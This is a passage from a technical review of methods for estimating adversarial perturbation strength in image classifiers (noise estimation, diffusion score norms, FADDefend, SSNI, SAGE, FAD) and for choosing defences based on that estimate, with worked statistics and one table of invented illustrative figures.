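That calculation treats all labels as 10 apart, but the κ labels are only 5 apart. The error of 6.79 also averages two unrelated quantities. Guo and colleagues trained further versions on FGSM and PGD alone, with three victims each, and got errors of 5.96 and 6.02. If the full network also had an error of 5.96 on those two attacks, its error on κ must have been about 8.2, and rounding would give the correct κ only 24% of the time.

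Even for ε, the ordinary classifier may be better at finding the exact level. On the same FGSM and PGD data, it got the attack, the victim and the setting all right 82.96% of the time. If the regression network's errors are normally distributed, its root-mean-square error of 5.96 corresponds to getting the setting alone right only 60% of the time. But the errors may not be normally distributed. A network that was exactly right on 90% of images and wrong by 19 on the rest would have nearly the same root-mean-square error. The distribution of errors at each budget would show which method finds the exact level more often.

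MTAA's range is a greater obstacle to using it for intensity, because it starts at 10/255, above the 8/255 that most tests use as their largest budget. An error of 6 or 7 grey levels is small on a scale that runs to 200, where always predicting the average would give an error of about 58, but it would cover most of a scale from 0 to 8. Adding clean images with a setting of 0 raised the error to 7.21, but that test included no perturbations between 0 and 10/255.

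The budget is also a poor measure of the perturbation's actual size at the top of the range. If the original pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 255, and FGSM raised as many as it lowered, a budget of 200/255 would produce an RMS change of only about 138 grey levels, because most values would reach 0 or 255 before changing by the full 200 levels.

### The score norm of a diffusion model

A diffusion model can estimate perturbation intensity without being trained on any attacks. It learns to remove noise, and in doing so learns how to change an image to make it more typical of the training images. The direction of this change is given by a vector called the score, ∇ₓ log p(x), where p is the probability density of clean images. The length of this vector, ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖, is the score norm.

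A normal distribution shows how the norm of the score behaves. With mean μ and variance v, the score is −(x − μ)/v, so its norm grows with the distance from the mean, and grows faster where v is small. Clean images vary little in their finest detail, so a fine-grained perturbation should raise the norm much more than an equally large change in overall brightness. The smallest eigenvalue of the patches also depends on this low variation, but the diffusion model learns from its training images in which directions they vary little.

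*Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* was an early use of the norm for detection. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) reports that attacked images usually had higher norms than clean ones, except under joint attacks, which also targeted the score model. The norm also depends on the noise level t at which the defender evaluates the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, compared 200 clean and attacked ImageNet images and found considerable overlap at every noise level. They therefore average the score over many levels:

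EPS(x) = E_{t∼U(0,T)} ∇ₓ log p_t(x)

This is the expected perturbation score, where "perturbation" means the noise the defender adds, not the attacker's δ. Here p_t is the density of clean images after noise of level t is added, and T is the highest noise level in the average.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the attack shifts this score in proportion to δ, if clean images follow a normal distribution with the same variance σ_x² in every direction. The expected score is then zero for a clean image and −cδ for an attacked one, where

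c = E_t[1 / (γ_t² σ_x² + σ_t²)]

Here γ_t is the factor by which the diffusion process shrinks the image, and σ_t² is the variance of the noise it adds. The random variation around those averages is the same in both cases. If its variance is σ_S² per pixel value, the expected squared norm is

E‖EPS(x + δ)‖² = d·σ_S² + c²‖δ‖²

The first term is present in clean images too, so the norm is not proportional to the size of the perturbation. When that term is large, a faint δ adds very little to the norm.

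This model also predicts that the detector is very insensitive. For a single noise level close to zero, the squared norm rises by one natural standard deviation when ‖δ‖² = σ_x²√(2d). For 32×32 colour images with a pixel standard deviation of 64 grey levels, a perturbation would need an RMS change of about 10 grey levels to cause that rise. If the norm works for fainter attacks, it is because real images vary little in their fine detail, a property the proof leaves out.

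In 2025, Sun and colleagues attacked one batch of CIFAR-10 images with PGD at budgets from 0 to 8/255 and found that the norm rose with the budget. Their purifier, SSNI, uses this relationship to decide how much noise each image needs. The result supports the norm as a measure of intensity, but one batch, one attack and one dataset are little evidence for a general scale. The trend also does not show how large the error is for a single image. To estimate that error, the defender needs the spread of the norm at each budget.

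They use the expected perturbation score instead of the score at a single noise level. In a separate test, using the norm of the single-level score improved accuracy on clean images but lowered it on attacked ones, which they attribute to the norm's sensitivity to the chosen noise level.

Zhang and colleagues point out that any norm discards the direction of the score. Their detector compares the whole score with the scores of a set of clean images, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions. This makes better use of the information, but the detector outputs a distance from clean images in general, which they use for a yes-or-no decision.

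Energy-based models, another type of generative model, do not always assign a lower density to a more heavily perturbed image. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, measured the density that such a model assigned to attacked images. For L∞ attacks, the density rose with ε until the attacks were almost undetectable, while L2 attacks remained detectable with some reliability. Density differs from the score norm, which is the magnitude of the gradient of log p. Still, the result is a reason to check, for each type of attack, that an intensity measure based on a generative model rises with perturbation size.

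### The smallest size an estimator can detect

A statistic from 2018 illustrates the lower limit. Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, treated each colour channel as a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much each of a series of simple patterns contributes to the picture. The first few are large and the rest are small. Kumar added up the squares of the small ones:

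ρ = Σ_{i≥m} s_i²

The cut-off m is the first position at which, in 95% of clean training images, the singular value is at most 1% of the image's largest. A new image counts as adversarial if its ρ is below the 5th or above the 95th percentile for clean images, so the test flags about 10% of clean images.

According to Kumar's analysis, a perturbation changes ρ by an amount of order ε². Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore makes the change 10,000 times smaller. On MNIST, the test detected every attacked image at ε = 0.01 and above, but it could not identify FGSM images at ε = 0.0001.

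If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is 0.03 grey levels, and rounding would erase it in an ordinary image file. The next budget Kumar reports is 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels, so the practical lower limit lies somewhere between the two. On CIFAR-10, the share of FGSM images that the test flagged fell from 90% at ε = 0.01 to 81% at ε = 0.3, so the statistic is unproven as a measure of perturbation size even above that limit.

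The same square law limits blind noise estimation. If a picture has noise of level n and the perturbation, of level r, is white and unrelated to that noise, the total is √(n² + r²). With n = 3 grey levels, a perturbation of r = 1 raises the total from 3 to 3.16, while r = 8 raises it to 8.5. To recover r, the defender subtracts n² from the squared total and takes the square root, so a small error Δn in the assumed camera noise changes the result by about nΔn/r. If Δn is 0.3, the error is roughly 0.9 grey levels at r = 1 and 0.11 at r = 8. Blind noise estimation therefore can't distinguish a faint perturbation from slightly higher camera noise.

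A network that recognises the pattern of an attack can work on perturbations below the limit based on energy. FAD did so for AutoAttack perturbations of at most 0.66 grey levels RMS, but only on attacks against its own victim model, whereas the energy limit applies to any victim model.

Testing several images together also lowers the detection limit, because chance variation averages out. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones, measuring how widely the classifier's internal features spread and how they respond to added Gaussian noise. With ten images per batch, the test detected attacks at 4/255 almost every time, and outperformed earlier batch tests at budgets down to 1/255. An older test based on MMD detected 91% of attacked batches of 100 images, but only 59% of batches of 20.

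USAD does not output a perturbation size. Converting its statistic into one would be difficult for mixed traffic, since a few strong perturbations and many faint ones could give the same value. Zhou and colleagues also warn that harmless changes in the incoming images can trigger the test.

### Training data, cost and units

The estimators differ in what they need and in what their numbers mean:

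| Estimator | Training data | Computation per image | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind noise estimation | none | about 0.3 billion multiplications per pass, 224×224 colour | noise level per channel, in grey levels |
| MTAA | 48,000 attacked images and their clean originals | 21 billion operations | ε × 255, or κ for Carlini–Wagner |
| Expected perturbation score | clean images for the diffusion model, plus a clean reference set | about 0.5 seconds on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on ImageNet | a norm with no fixed scale |
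| Singular-value statistic | clean images to set the limits | one matrix decomposition per channel | a sum of squares |

The figure for blind noise estimation counts only the computation of the covariance matrices, which is most of the total. The times for the expected perturbation score are how much longer DiffPure took on a data-centre processor when Sun and colleagues added the score and adjusted the noise. They used 5,000 clean images as the reference set.

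Only blind noise estimation gives a value in the units of the intensity scale, and that value is correct only for white noise. A researcher has to calibrate the score norm and the singular-value statistic by measuring them on images with known perturbation sizes and fitting a curve. The curve may differ between attacks because both statistics depend on a perturbation's shape as well as its size.

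No estimator from 2025 or 2026 appears to predict the realised norm of an adversarial perturbation directly. A simple one would keep MTAA's regression but replace its labels with the measured RMS change, r, of each saved image, which can be less than one grey level. This would put Carlini–Wagner images on the same scale as the others. Training on log r instead of r would give a doubling from 1 to 2 grey levels the same weight as one from 4 to 8, so errors at large budgets would not dominate the loss. Log r is undefined for clean images, where r is zero, so the model would need a separate yes-or-no output to identify them.

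## Choosing a defence from the estimated intensity

A system can compare an intensity estimate with a threshold to choose between two defences, or use the estimate to set the strength of one adjustable defence. It can also skip the estimate and learn from examples which defence each image needs. Researchers have tried all three approaches, although the most detailed tests of learned selection used network traffic instead of images.

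### Early two-stage defences

Defences that treat small and large perturbations differently are older than intensity classifiers. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained autoencoders on clean images only. An autoencoder reproduces images well if they resemble its training data and badly if they don't, so the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

is a rough measure of how far an image is from normal ones. MagNet rejects any image whose error is above a threshold. It replaces every other image with the autoencoder's output, which should be closer to a clean picture, and passes that to the classifier.

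The operator decides how many false alarms are acceptable and sets the threshold to match, using only clean validation images. Because some perturbations barely change the reconstruction error, a second detector compares the classifier's output for the original image with its output for the reconstructed one, and rejects the image if the two differ too much.

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that MagNet's detector filters out images with large perturbations, and its autoencoder corrects the small perturbations that remain. MagNet therefore sorts images into two groups by perturbation intensity, but it classifies only those with small perturbations and rejects the rest. On MNIST, it correctly classified or rejected more than 99% of adversarial images for nine of ten attacks. Because this figure counts rejections as successes, it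 isn't comparable with the accuracy of a defence that has to classify every image. The attacks were also not adapted to MagNet, and *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) soon disputed its robustness.

*Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts images by the type of perturbation instead of its size. Its system, PROTECTOR, first predicts the type of attack, for example L1, L2 or L∞, then passes the image to a classifier trained to resist that type. (The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes.) On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR was over 5% more accurate than earlier defences that trained a single model against all three norms.

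*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) also selects a defence by attack type. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and learns a text-like description of each attack. It then sends each incoming image to the part of the network whose description best matches the image. Both systems use a predicted property of the perturbation to choose a specialised model, but neither uses the perturbation's size.

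### A threshold on the estimated noise

FADDefend, which Zhu and colleagues presented in 2022, is the simplest design based on size. It processes each image in these steps:

1. Estimate the noise level with the blind noise estimator from 2013.
2. If the estimate is below 2.13, compress the image as a JPEG at quality 95 and flip it left to right.
3. If the estimate is higher, first rebuild the image with a deep image prior, stopping after 400 steps, and then compress and flip it in the same way.

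The deep image prior is an untrained network f with weights θ. Its input z is random noise that stays fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise

‖f_θ(z) − (x + δ)‖²

As in DIPDefend, stopping early keeps much of the perturbation out of the result. DIPDefend takes about 500 steps, but FADDefend can stop sooner because the rebuilt image only has to be clean enough for compression and flipping to deal with the remaining perturbation.

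JPEG compression at quality 95 removes little detail. Flipping the image is meant to break up the structure of the perturbation, while most objects look much the same when mirrored. Zhu and colleagues found that compression and flipping together worked better than compression alone and depended less on the quality setting. They also warn that flipping changes the meaning of some images, such as those of numbers.

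To find the threshold, they used 500 images, set a target accuracy of 50%, and chose the noise level at which the defence's accuracy crossed that target. They describe this as a balance between accuracy and time. The level found this way is not necessarily the one at which the two branches are equally accurate, which would be the best threshold for accuracy alone. To include time, a designer can measure both branches at each estimated noise level s and rebuild the image only where

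A_heavy(s) − A_light(s) > λ · (extra seconds)

Here A_heavy and A_light are the accuracies with and without the rebuilding step, and λ is the accuracy the designer would give up to save one second.

If the estimator ran on pixel values from 0 to 255, the threshold is just above an FGSM budget of 2/255, provided that the perturbation behaves like white noise and the picture has no noise of its own. Camera noise of only 0.73 grey levels would push such an image over the threshold, since √(2² + 0.73²) ≈ 2.13. Correlation between neighbouring pixels lowers the estimate. In the earlier example, the estimate was 35% of the true size, so a perturbation would need a budget of about 6/255 to reach the threshold. The perturbation size needed to cross the threshold can therefore vary considerably with the camera and the attack.

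The following table gives FADDefend's accuracy on ResNet152, in percent. Columns 2 to 16 are L∞ budgets in units of 1/255, and the averages weight clean images and each budget equally. The last column gives the average accuracy when a perfect intensity label is used to choose among the four fixed defences from the earlier comparison.

| Attack | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Average | Perfect label, four fixed defences |
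|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94 | 62 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 57.2 | 54.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 94 | 81 | 75 | 60 | 44 | 70.8 | 65.2 |
| PGD | 94 | 66 | 72 | 66 | 65 | 72.6 | 67.8 |
| BIM | 94 | 68 | 78 | 70 | 84 | 78.8 | 74.0 |

FADDefend beats a perfect choice among the other four defences by 3.2 to 5.6 points. The comparison already assumes perfect labels, so better grading cannot explain that lead. At least one of FADDefend's two branches must therefore be better than the older defences on some images. Zhu and colleagues show that the full system outperforms compression and flipping alone, but they do not report the accuracy of rebuilding every image, so we can't tell whether the threshold improves accuracy or only saves time.

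The FADDefend paper also does not report how often the grading step put an image in the right group, but the running times give some indirect evidence. The original deep image prior took 52.9 seconds for about 900 steps and DIPDefend took 31.0 seconds for about 500, so each step takes roughly 0.06 seconds. At that speed, 400 steps take about 24 seconds. FADDefend averaged 13.6 seconds, which suggests that it rebuilt a little over half of the 1,000 test images and gave the others only the fast treatment.

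FADDefend takes 17.4 seconds less than DIPDefend. Stopping at 400 steps accounts for about 6 of those seconds, and not rebuilding every image accounts for about 11. The saving would be larger in ordinary traffic if most clean images fall below the threshold. The share that does is unknown, but FADDefend's 94% accuracy on clean images is encouraging, because DIPDefend, which rebuilds every image, reached 79%.

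FADDefend's accuracy advantage over DIPDefend nearly disappeared on another classifier. Zhu and colleagues ran the attacks against ResNet152 and gave the resulting images to VGG19, with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Averaged over the four attacks and three budgets, VGG19's accuracy was 56.5% with FADDefend, 56.3% with DIPDefend and 46.0% with no defence. On ResNet152, FADDefend led DIPDefend by 12.5 points at these budgets. On VGG19, the two defences had the same rounded accuracy for every attack at the largest budget, and FADDefend's advantage on this classifier is mainly speed.

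### Adjusting the noise continuously

A threshold treats an estimate of 2.1 very differently from one of 2.2. Sun and colleagues avoid this jump in SSNI, which adjusts how much noise a diffusion purifier adds to each image. They start from the purifier's usual noise level t*, counted in diffusion steps, and scale it according to the norm of the image's expected perturbation score:

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(‖EPS(x)‖ − μ) / τ))

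Here μ is the mean norm of 5,000 clean images, τ determines how gradually the noise level changes, and b raises its maximum. With t* = 100, τ = 20 and b = 0, an image whose norm equals μ receives 100 / (1 + 1) = 50 steps of noise. An image whose norm is 40 above μ receives 100 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 88 steps, and one 40 below μ receives about 12.

This rule reduces to simpler ones at extreme values of τ. As τ approaches zero, the curve becomes a threshold at μ, with no noise below it and the full t* + b above it. When τ is very large, every image receives about half the maximum, whatever its norm. At τ = 20, the value Sun and colleagues chose, an error of 10 in the norm of an image near the mean changes its noise level by about 12 steps. A small estimation error therefore has a limited effect, whereas with a threshold it could give the image the wrong treatment.

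Clean images benefit from less noise because purification can change their category. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with two clusters of data, at 1 and −1, where noise can carry a point from one cluster to the other. Suppose the purifier returns each noisy value to the cluster on its own side of zero. A value that started at 1 then ends up in the wrong cluster with probability

Φ(−√(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)))

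This is 2.3% when ᾱ_t = 0.8 and 15.9% when ᾱ_t = 0.5. The error appears even if nobody has attacked the image.

Sun and colleagues added SSNI to DiffPure and to two later purifiers, GDMP (2022) and GNS (2023). The attacks took the whole defence into account and recomputed the noise level at each step. The tests used a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. Each entry below gives the accuracy with a fixed noise level, followed by the accuracy with SSNI.

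| Dataset and purifier | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.71% → 93.29% | 47.98% → 48.63% |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP | 92.45% → 94.08% | 36.72% → 40.95% |
| CIFAR-10, GNS | 90.10% → 93.55% | 56.05% → 56.45% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 68.23% → 70.25% | 30.34% → 33.66% |
| ImageNet, GDMP | 74.22% → 75.07% | 0.39% → 5.21% |
| ImageNet, GNS | 70.18% → 72.69% | 42.45% → 43.48% |

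On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy rose by 3.58 points on clean images but only 0.65 points on attacked ones. The test used 512 images, so the gain on clean images amounts to about 18 images and the gain under attack to about three, which is roughly the same size as the variation between runs. On ImageNet, however, DiffPure and GDMP gained more on attacked images than on clean ones. Sun and colleagues' combination of DiffPure with a Swin transformer also did so on CIFAR-10, gaining 2.54 points on attacked images and only 0.19 on clean ones.

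These comparisons do not isolate the value of a continuous estimate. SSNI adds less noise to the average clean image than the fixed setting does, which could explain much of the gain on clean images. A fairer test would compare SSNI with a fixed noise level equal to its average, and with a binary detector that chooses between two levels. If the binary version did equally well, the score norm would be useful for separating clean from attacked images but not for estimating how strong an attack is.

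Sun and colleagues also tried a linear rule, which scales the noise level from zero for the image with the lowest norm to t* for the one with the highest, then adds b. It improved clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy under the L∞ attack for all six combinations of purifier and classifier, by up to 4.1 points. The rule's scale also depends on the most extreme images in the reference set, so a single unusual image can shift the noise level for all the others.

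The choice of b can change the result more than SSNI itself does. In one test with WideResNet-28-10, raising b from 0 to 30 increased accuracy under attack from 55.27% to 59.18% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.34% to 92.97%. Because b multiplies the whole sigmoid curve, raising it also adds noise to clean images. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 39.33% at b = 0 to 43.88% at b = 50, then fell to 40.05% at b = 150. A designer should therefore choose b on separate validation images and keep it fixed for the final test.

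The time SSNI adds matters most for fast purifiers. On ImageNet, it raised DiffPure's time per image by 61%, from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds, although Sun and colleagues call the extra step lightweight. The increase was 16% for GNS, which is slower.

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), a paper on audio, cites SSNI as the method that replaced a shared noise level with one for each sample.

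The amount of noise can also vary within an image. Pei and colleagues add more noise to the regions that most strongly activate the classifier's layers, where a perturbation matters more, and less to the rest. During denoising, the model first fills in the noisier regions to match their surroundings, then cleans the whole image. The method uses the same two noise levels for every image and does not estimate the perturbation's strength.

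### Learning which defence works

A learned selector chooses a defence without first assigning an intensity label. The designer runs every defence on each training image, records which gave the best result, and trains a classifier to predict that choice from the image. The classifier can use anything visible in the image, including its texture and the type of attack, whereas an intensity label contains only the perturbation's size.

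*SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) built such a selector for systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. Each sample was a list of 41 to 68 measurements instead of an image. The researchers combined nine attacks with ten defences, labelled each training sample with its best defence, and trained a model based on decision trees to choose among the defences.

The test is relevant to intensity because all adversarial training samples had ε = 0.1, while the test samples had ε = 0.01, 0.2 or 0.3. The table below gives macro F1 scores averaged over the nine attacks. Macro F1 combines missed detections and false alarms and gives every traffic category equal weight. The "best fixed" column uses the defence with the best average on the training attacks, and the "perfect choice" column uses the best defence for each sample, chosen in hindsight.

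| Dataset | Best fixed | SAGE | Perfect choice | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 76.23 | 85.03 | 93.40 | 51% |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 59.49 | 61.43 | 83.33 | 8% |
| X-IIoTID | 80.25 | 84.85 | 95.85 | 29% |
| Edge-IIoTset | 79.65 | 82.61 | 86.45 | 44% |

SAGE improved on the best fixed defence on all four datasets, by 1.9 to 8.8 points. The abstract reports an average improvement of 201%, but that figure is a relative gain from one dataset, WUSTL-IIoT. The score against the DeepFool attack rose there from 2.13 to 40.47, a gain of 1,800%, which adds 200 percentage points to the average over nine attacks. SAGE did worse than the fixed defence against five of those nine attacks.

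The averages also combine the three test strengths, so they do not show whether the selector worked as well at 0.01 as at 0.3. The scoring formula multiplies each defence's F1 score by the share of samples sent to that defence, then adds the results. If those F1 scores come from the whole test set, the formula measures how often SAGE chose generally good defences, but not whether it matched them to the right samples. For example, if two defences each succeed on a different half of the samples, a perfect selector would be right every time, but a formula based on the defences' overall accuracies would give it only 50%. Scoring the complete system's final decisions would avoid this problem.

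New kinds of attack were harder for SAGE than new strengths. When Chen and colleagues removed DeepFool from the training data, SAGE's score against that attack on WUSTL-IIoT fell from 36.24 to 0.99. The overall averages fell much less, because SAGE had still trained on the other attacks. Removing three attacks lowered the averages by 1.2 to 5.5 points, and on WUSTL-IIoT the average was below that of the best fixed defence. The fixed defence had an advantage, because it had been selected using all nine attacks.

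Comparing SAGE with an earlier version of the system, *DYNAMITE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), suggests how much an intensity label may leave out. In DYNAMITE, the perfect choice was the best defence for each combination of attack and strength, and it scored 81.78 against BIM on UNSW-NB15. In SAGE, the perfect choice was made separately for each sample, and it scored 95.09 against the same attack. Some of the difference may come from a defence that SAGE added, but the higher score is consistent with samples of equal perturbation strength needing different defences.

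Applying the method to images would take more computing time. Running DIPDefend on the 12,896 training images that Yang and colleagues used for FAD would take about 111 hours at 31 seconds each, and the other defences would add to that. SAGE reduces the work by using active learning to select the most informative samples for labelling. The best share of labelled samples was 1% on one dataset, 10% on another and 50% on the other two, so the reduction is hard to predict.

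Recording whether each defence succeeded on each image would also be better than storing only the name of the best one. Often several defences will classify an image correctly, and sometimes none will. A network trained on these yes-or-no results can predict each defence's probability of success. The system can then choose the fastest defence whose probability is high enough, or reject the image if all the probabilities are low. When someone replaces a defence, only the results for that defence need updating.

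### The cost of a wrong label

A grading system needs two tables to predict its accuracy. One is the confusion matrix C, where C(k, j) is the share of images in class k that the system labels j. The other contains the accuracies A(d, k) of each defence d on each class k. If d(j) is the defence assigned to label j and w_k is the share of traffic in class k, the expected accuracy is

Σ_k w_k Σ_j C(k, j) · A(d(j), k)

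Published results do not yet provide both tables for one system. Yang and colleagues give a confusion matrix for FAD but no defence accuracies, while Zhu and colleagues give defence accuracies but no confusion matrix. The figures in the following example are invented. They assume three classes and three treatments, with these accuracies in percent:

| Treatment (invented figures) | Clean | Faint | Heavy |
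|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 10 | 0 |
| Light | 90 | 75 | 30 |
| Strong | 75 | 65 | 60 |

The classifier labels the images as follows:

| True class (invented figures) | Labelled clean | Labelled faint | Labelled heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Faint | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Heavy | 0% | 10% | 90% |

If each image gets the treatment that matches its label, the expected accuracy on faint perturbations is 0.15 × 10 + 0.80 × 75 + 0.05 × 65 = 64.75%, compared with 75% if every label were correct. Nearly all of the loss comes from images labelled clean, because each of them loses 65 points of expected accuracy, while each image labelled heavy loses only 10. The number of labelling errors is therefore a poor guide to the loss in accuracy.

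The same calculation for the other classes makes it possible to compare several policies. The averages give the three classes equal weight.

| Policy (invented figures) | Clean | Faint | Heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong treatment for every image | 75.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| None if labelled clean, strong otherwise | 94.0 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| Matching treatment for each label | 94.6 | 64.8 | 57.0 | 72.1 |
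| Matching treatment, but light if labelled clean | 89.9 | 74.5 | 57.0 | 73.8 |
| Matching treatment with perfect labels | 95.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 76.7 |

With these figures, distinguishing faint from heavy perturbations adds 1.9 points over the policy that uses only a binary label. Lightly treating images labelled clean adds almost as much, without any improvement to the classifier. This treatment loses a few points on clean images but protects images with faint perturbations that the classifier missed.

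That change depends on the mix of incoming images. Once clean images outnumber faintly perturbed ones by more than about two to one, skipping the defence for images labelled clean gives higher overall accuracy. But overall accuracy gives a successful attack the same weight as an ordinary mistake. If an error on an attacked image counts ten times as much, the break-even ratio rises to about twenty to one.

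A classifier that outputs probabilities allows a better choice for each image. Instead of acting on the most likely class, the system selects the treatment with the highest value of

Σ_k p_k · A(d, k)

where p_k is the probability that the image belongs to class k, adjusted for the expected traffic. Suppose an image has a 60% chance of being clean, 35% of being faint and 5% of being heavy. The expected accuracy is 60.5% with no treatment, 81.75% with light treatment and 70.75% with strong treatment. Light treatment is the best choice even though the image is probably clean. If the only alternatives are clean and faint, leaving the image untreated is best only when the chance that it is clean exceeds about 93%.

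All these calculations assume that a defence works equally well on correctly and incorrectly labelled images of the same class. This may be false. Heavy texture, for example, could make a perturbation harder both to grade and to remove, and the two tables would then overestimate the system's accuracy. Running the complete system on labelled test images and comparing its accuracy with the predicted value would reveal the error.

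## Testing the intensity labels on familiar and unfamiliar images

FAD graded 99.63% of its main test images correctly, but those images were made with the same attack, victim model and perturbation budgets as its training data. Images in real use may differ in all three. Yang and colleagues also tested FAD on other attacks, other victim models and another norm, and its results ranged from nearly perfect to no better than guessing.

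### Measures for ordered classes

The basic record of a test is the confusion matrix. Plain accuracy uses only the correct labels in it, so calling a heavy perturbation clean costs no more than placing it one class too low. The average distance in classes takes the size of the error into account:

D = Σ |k − j| · O(k, j)

O(k, j) is the share of all test images that belong to class k and received label j. The average distance may look acceptable even when a classifier's answers contain no information. For example, in a test with four equally common classes, a classifier that always answers "class 1" has an average distance of (1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.

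Weighted kappa corrects for this by comparing D with the average distance that would result from shuffling the same labels randomly among the images:

κ = 1 − D / D_shuffled

Shuffling changes nothing for the classifier that always outputs "class 1", so its κ is 0. A perfect classifier has a κ of 1. Because κ depends on the mix of classes in the test, a tester should publish the confusion matrix with it so that readers can recalculate κ for the mix of classes in their own traffic.

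The false alarm rate on clean images should be reported separately, because clean images usually make up most of the input and detection rates mean little without that rate.

The accuracy of the whole system shows whether the intensity labels were useful, but it depends on what counts as a success. For systems that reject suspicious images, *A Few Large Shifts* counts an attacked image as handled correctly if the detector flags it or the classifier gets it right. By this measure, 99.27% of CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD were handled correctly at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The classifier alone got none of those images right, so every success was a rejection. A system that uses intensity labels to choose a purifier should count only correct final answers as successes and report rejections separately.

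The share of attacked images in real traffic is usually unknown, so *A Few Large Shifts* multiplies the system's accuracy on clean images by its accuracy on attacked ones to get a lower limit on overall accuracy for any mix. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so it can't fall below the smaller one, which is a tighter limit than the product. Under FGSM, the clean and attacked accuracies were 88.53% and 91.54% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 84.60% and 97.26% at a rate of 10%. The product is higher at the 10% rate, but the smaller accuracy is higher at the 5% rate, so the choice of limit can change which setting is preferred.

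### What 410 test pictures can establish

FAD raised no false alarms on the 410 clean pictures in its main test. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^410. The largest p that still gives it a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/410) ≈ 0.0073

The upper limit given earlier corresponds to roughly 7,000 false alarms per million clean images. As a rule of thumb, if n clean images produce no false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

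Another of FAD's tests suggests that the false-alarm rate is above zero. The percentages Yang and colleagues report for attacks on a second victim model match a test set of 814 pictures, with false alarms on three of the clean ones. That is a rate of 0.37%, or 3,700 per million, with an upper limit of about 0.95% calculated in the same way.

The main test's 1,640 images were four versions of each of 410 pictures, so the attacked images add less evidence than the same number of unrelated images would. If a picture's texture makes its perturbation hard to grade, the error may recur at several perturbation budgets. Confidence intervals should therefore use the picture as the unit, for example by resampling pictures together with all their versions.

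If the classifier outputs probabilities, the tester can also choose the false-alarm rate. *A Few Large Shifts* gives a rule for setting the threshold to meet a target rate α. The tester scores n clean images that were not used in training, sorts the scores from least to most suspicious, and uses the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. A new clean image from the same population will then exceed the threshold with a probability of at most α. For an intensity classifier, the score could be the total probability of all classes above 0. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 clean images. With 410, the lowest possible target is about 0.24%.

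The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a single small set can miss the target by a wide margin. With a target of 5%, the standard deviation of the actual rate across calibration sets was 2.00 percentage points for sets of 100 images and 0.25 points for sets of 2,500.

### Other attacks on the same victim model

Yang and colleagues trained FAD on AutoAttack images made against one ResNet-34 classifier. They also tested it on FGSM and PGD images made against the same classifier, at the same three L2 budgets. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

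| Test images | Classified as clean | As 1 | As 2 | As 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L2 = 1 | 7 | 403 | 0 | 0 | 98.29% |
| FGSM, L2 = 2 | 0 | 11 | 399 | 0 | 97.32% |
| FGSM, L2 = 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 410 | 100% |
| PGD, L2 = 1 | 4 | 406 | 0 | 0 | 99.02% |
| PGD, L2 = 2 | 0 | 15 | 395 | 0 | 96.34% |
| PGD, L2 = 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 410 | 100% |

The average distance across the FGSM images and the 410 clean pictures is 18/1,640 ≈ 0.011 classes. Shuffled labels would give about 1.25, so weighted kappa is 0.991. All 37 errors in the table are one class too low. For a system that chooses defences, underestimating the intensity is usually worse than overestimating it, because the image gets too little processing or none.

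These results show that FAD did not depend on AutoAttack's exact procedure, but the test was easy. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD, and FGSM follows the same gradient in one step. Binary detectors can also transfer easily between such attacks. The detector in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) was trained only on FGSM and averaged 99.80% accuracy against other gradient attacks.

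FAD's accuracy also depended little on which attack it was trained on. Averaged over clean images and the three attacks at three budgets, accuracy was 98.95% after training on AutoAttack, 98.40% after FGSM and 97.71% after PGD. The lowest figure for any attack and budget was 91.46%, for the PGD-trained version on FGSM images with a norm of 2. Yang and colleagues quote the 98.95% average in their introduction, but it covers only attacks on the original victim model.

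Carlini–Wagner images were harder for FAD, which detected 71.80% of them, compared with 81.36% for a method designed for that attack and less than 50% for SID and SpectralDefense. The 71.80% includes every image that FAD flagged, whether or not it put the image in the right class.

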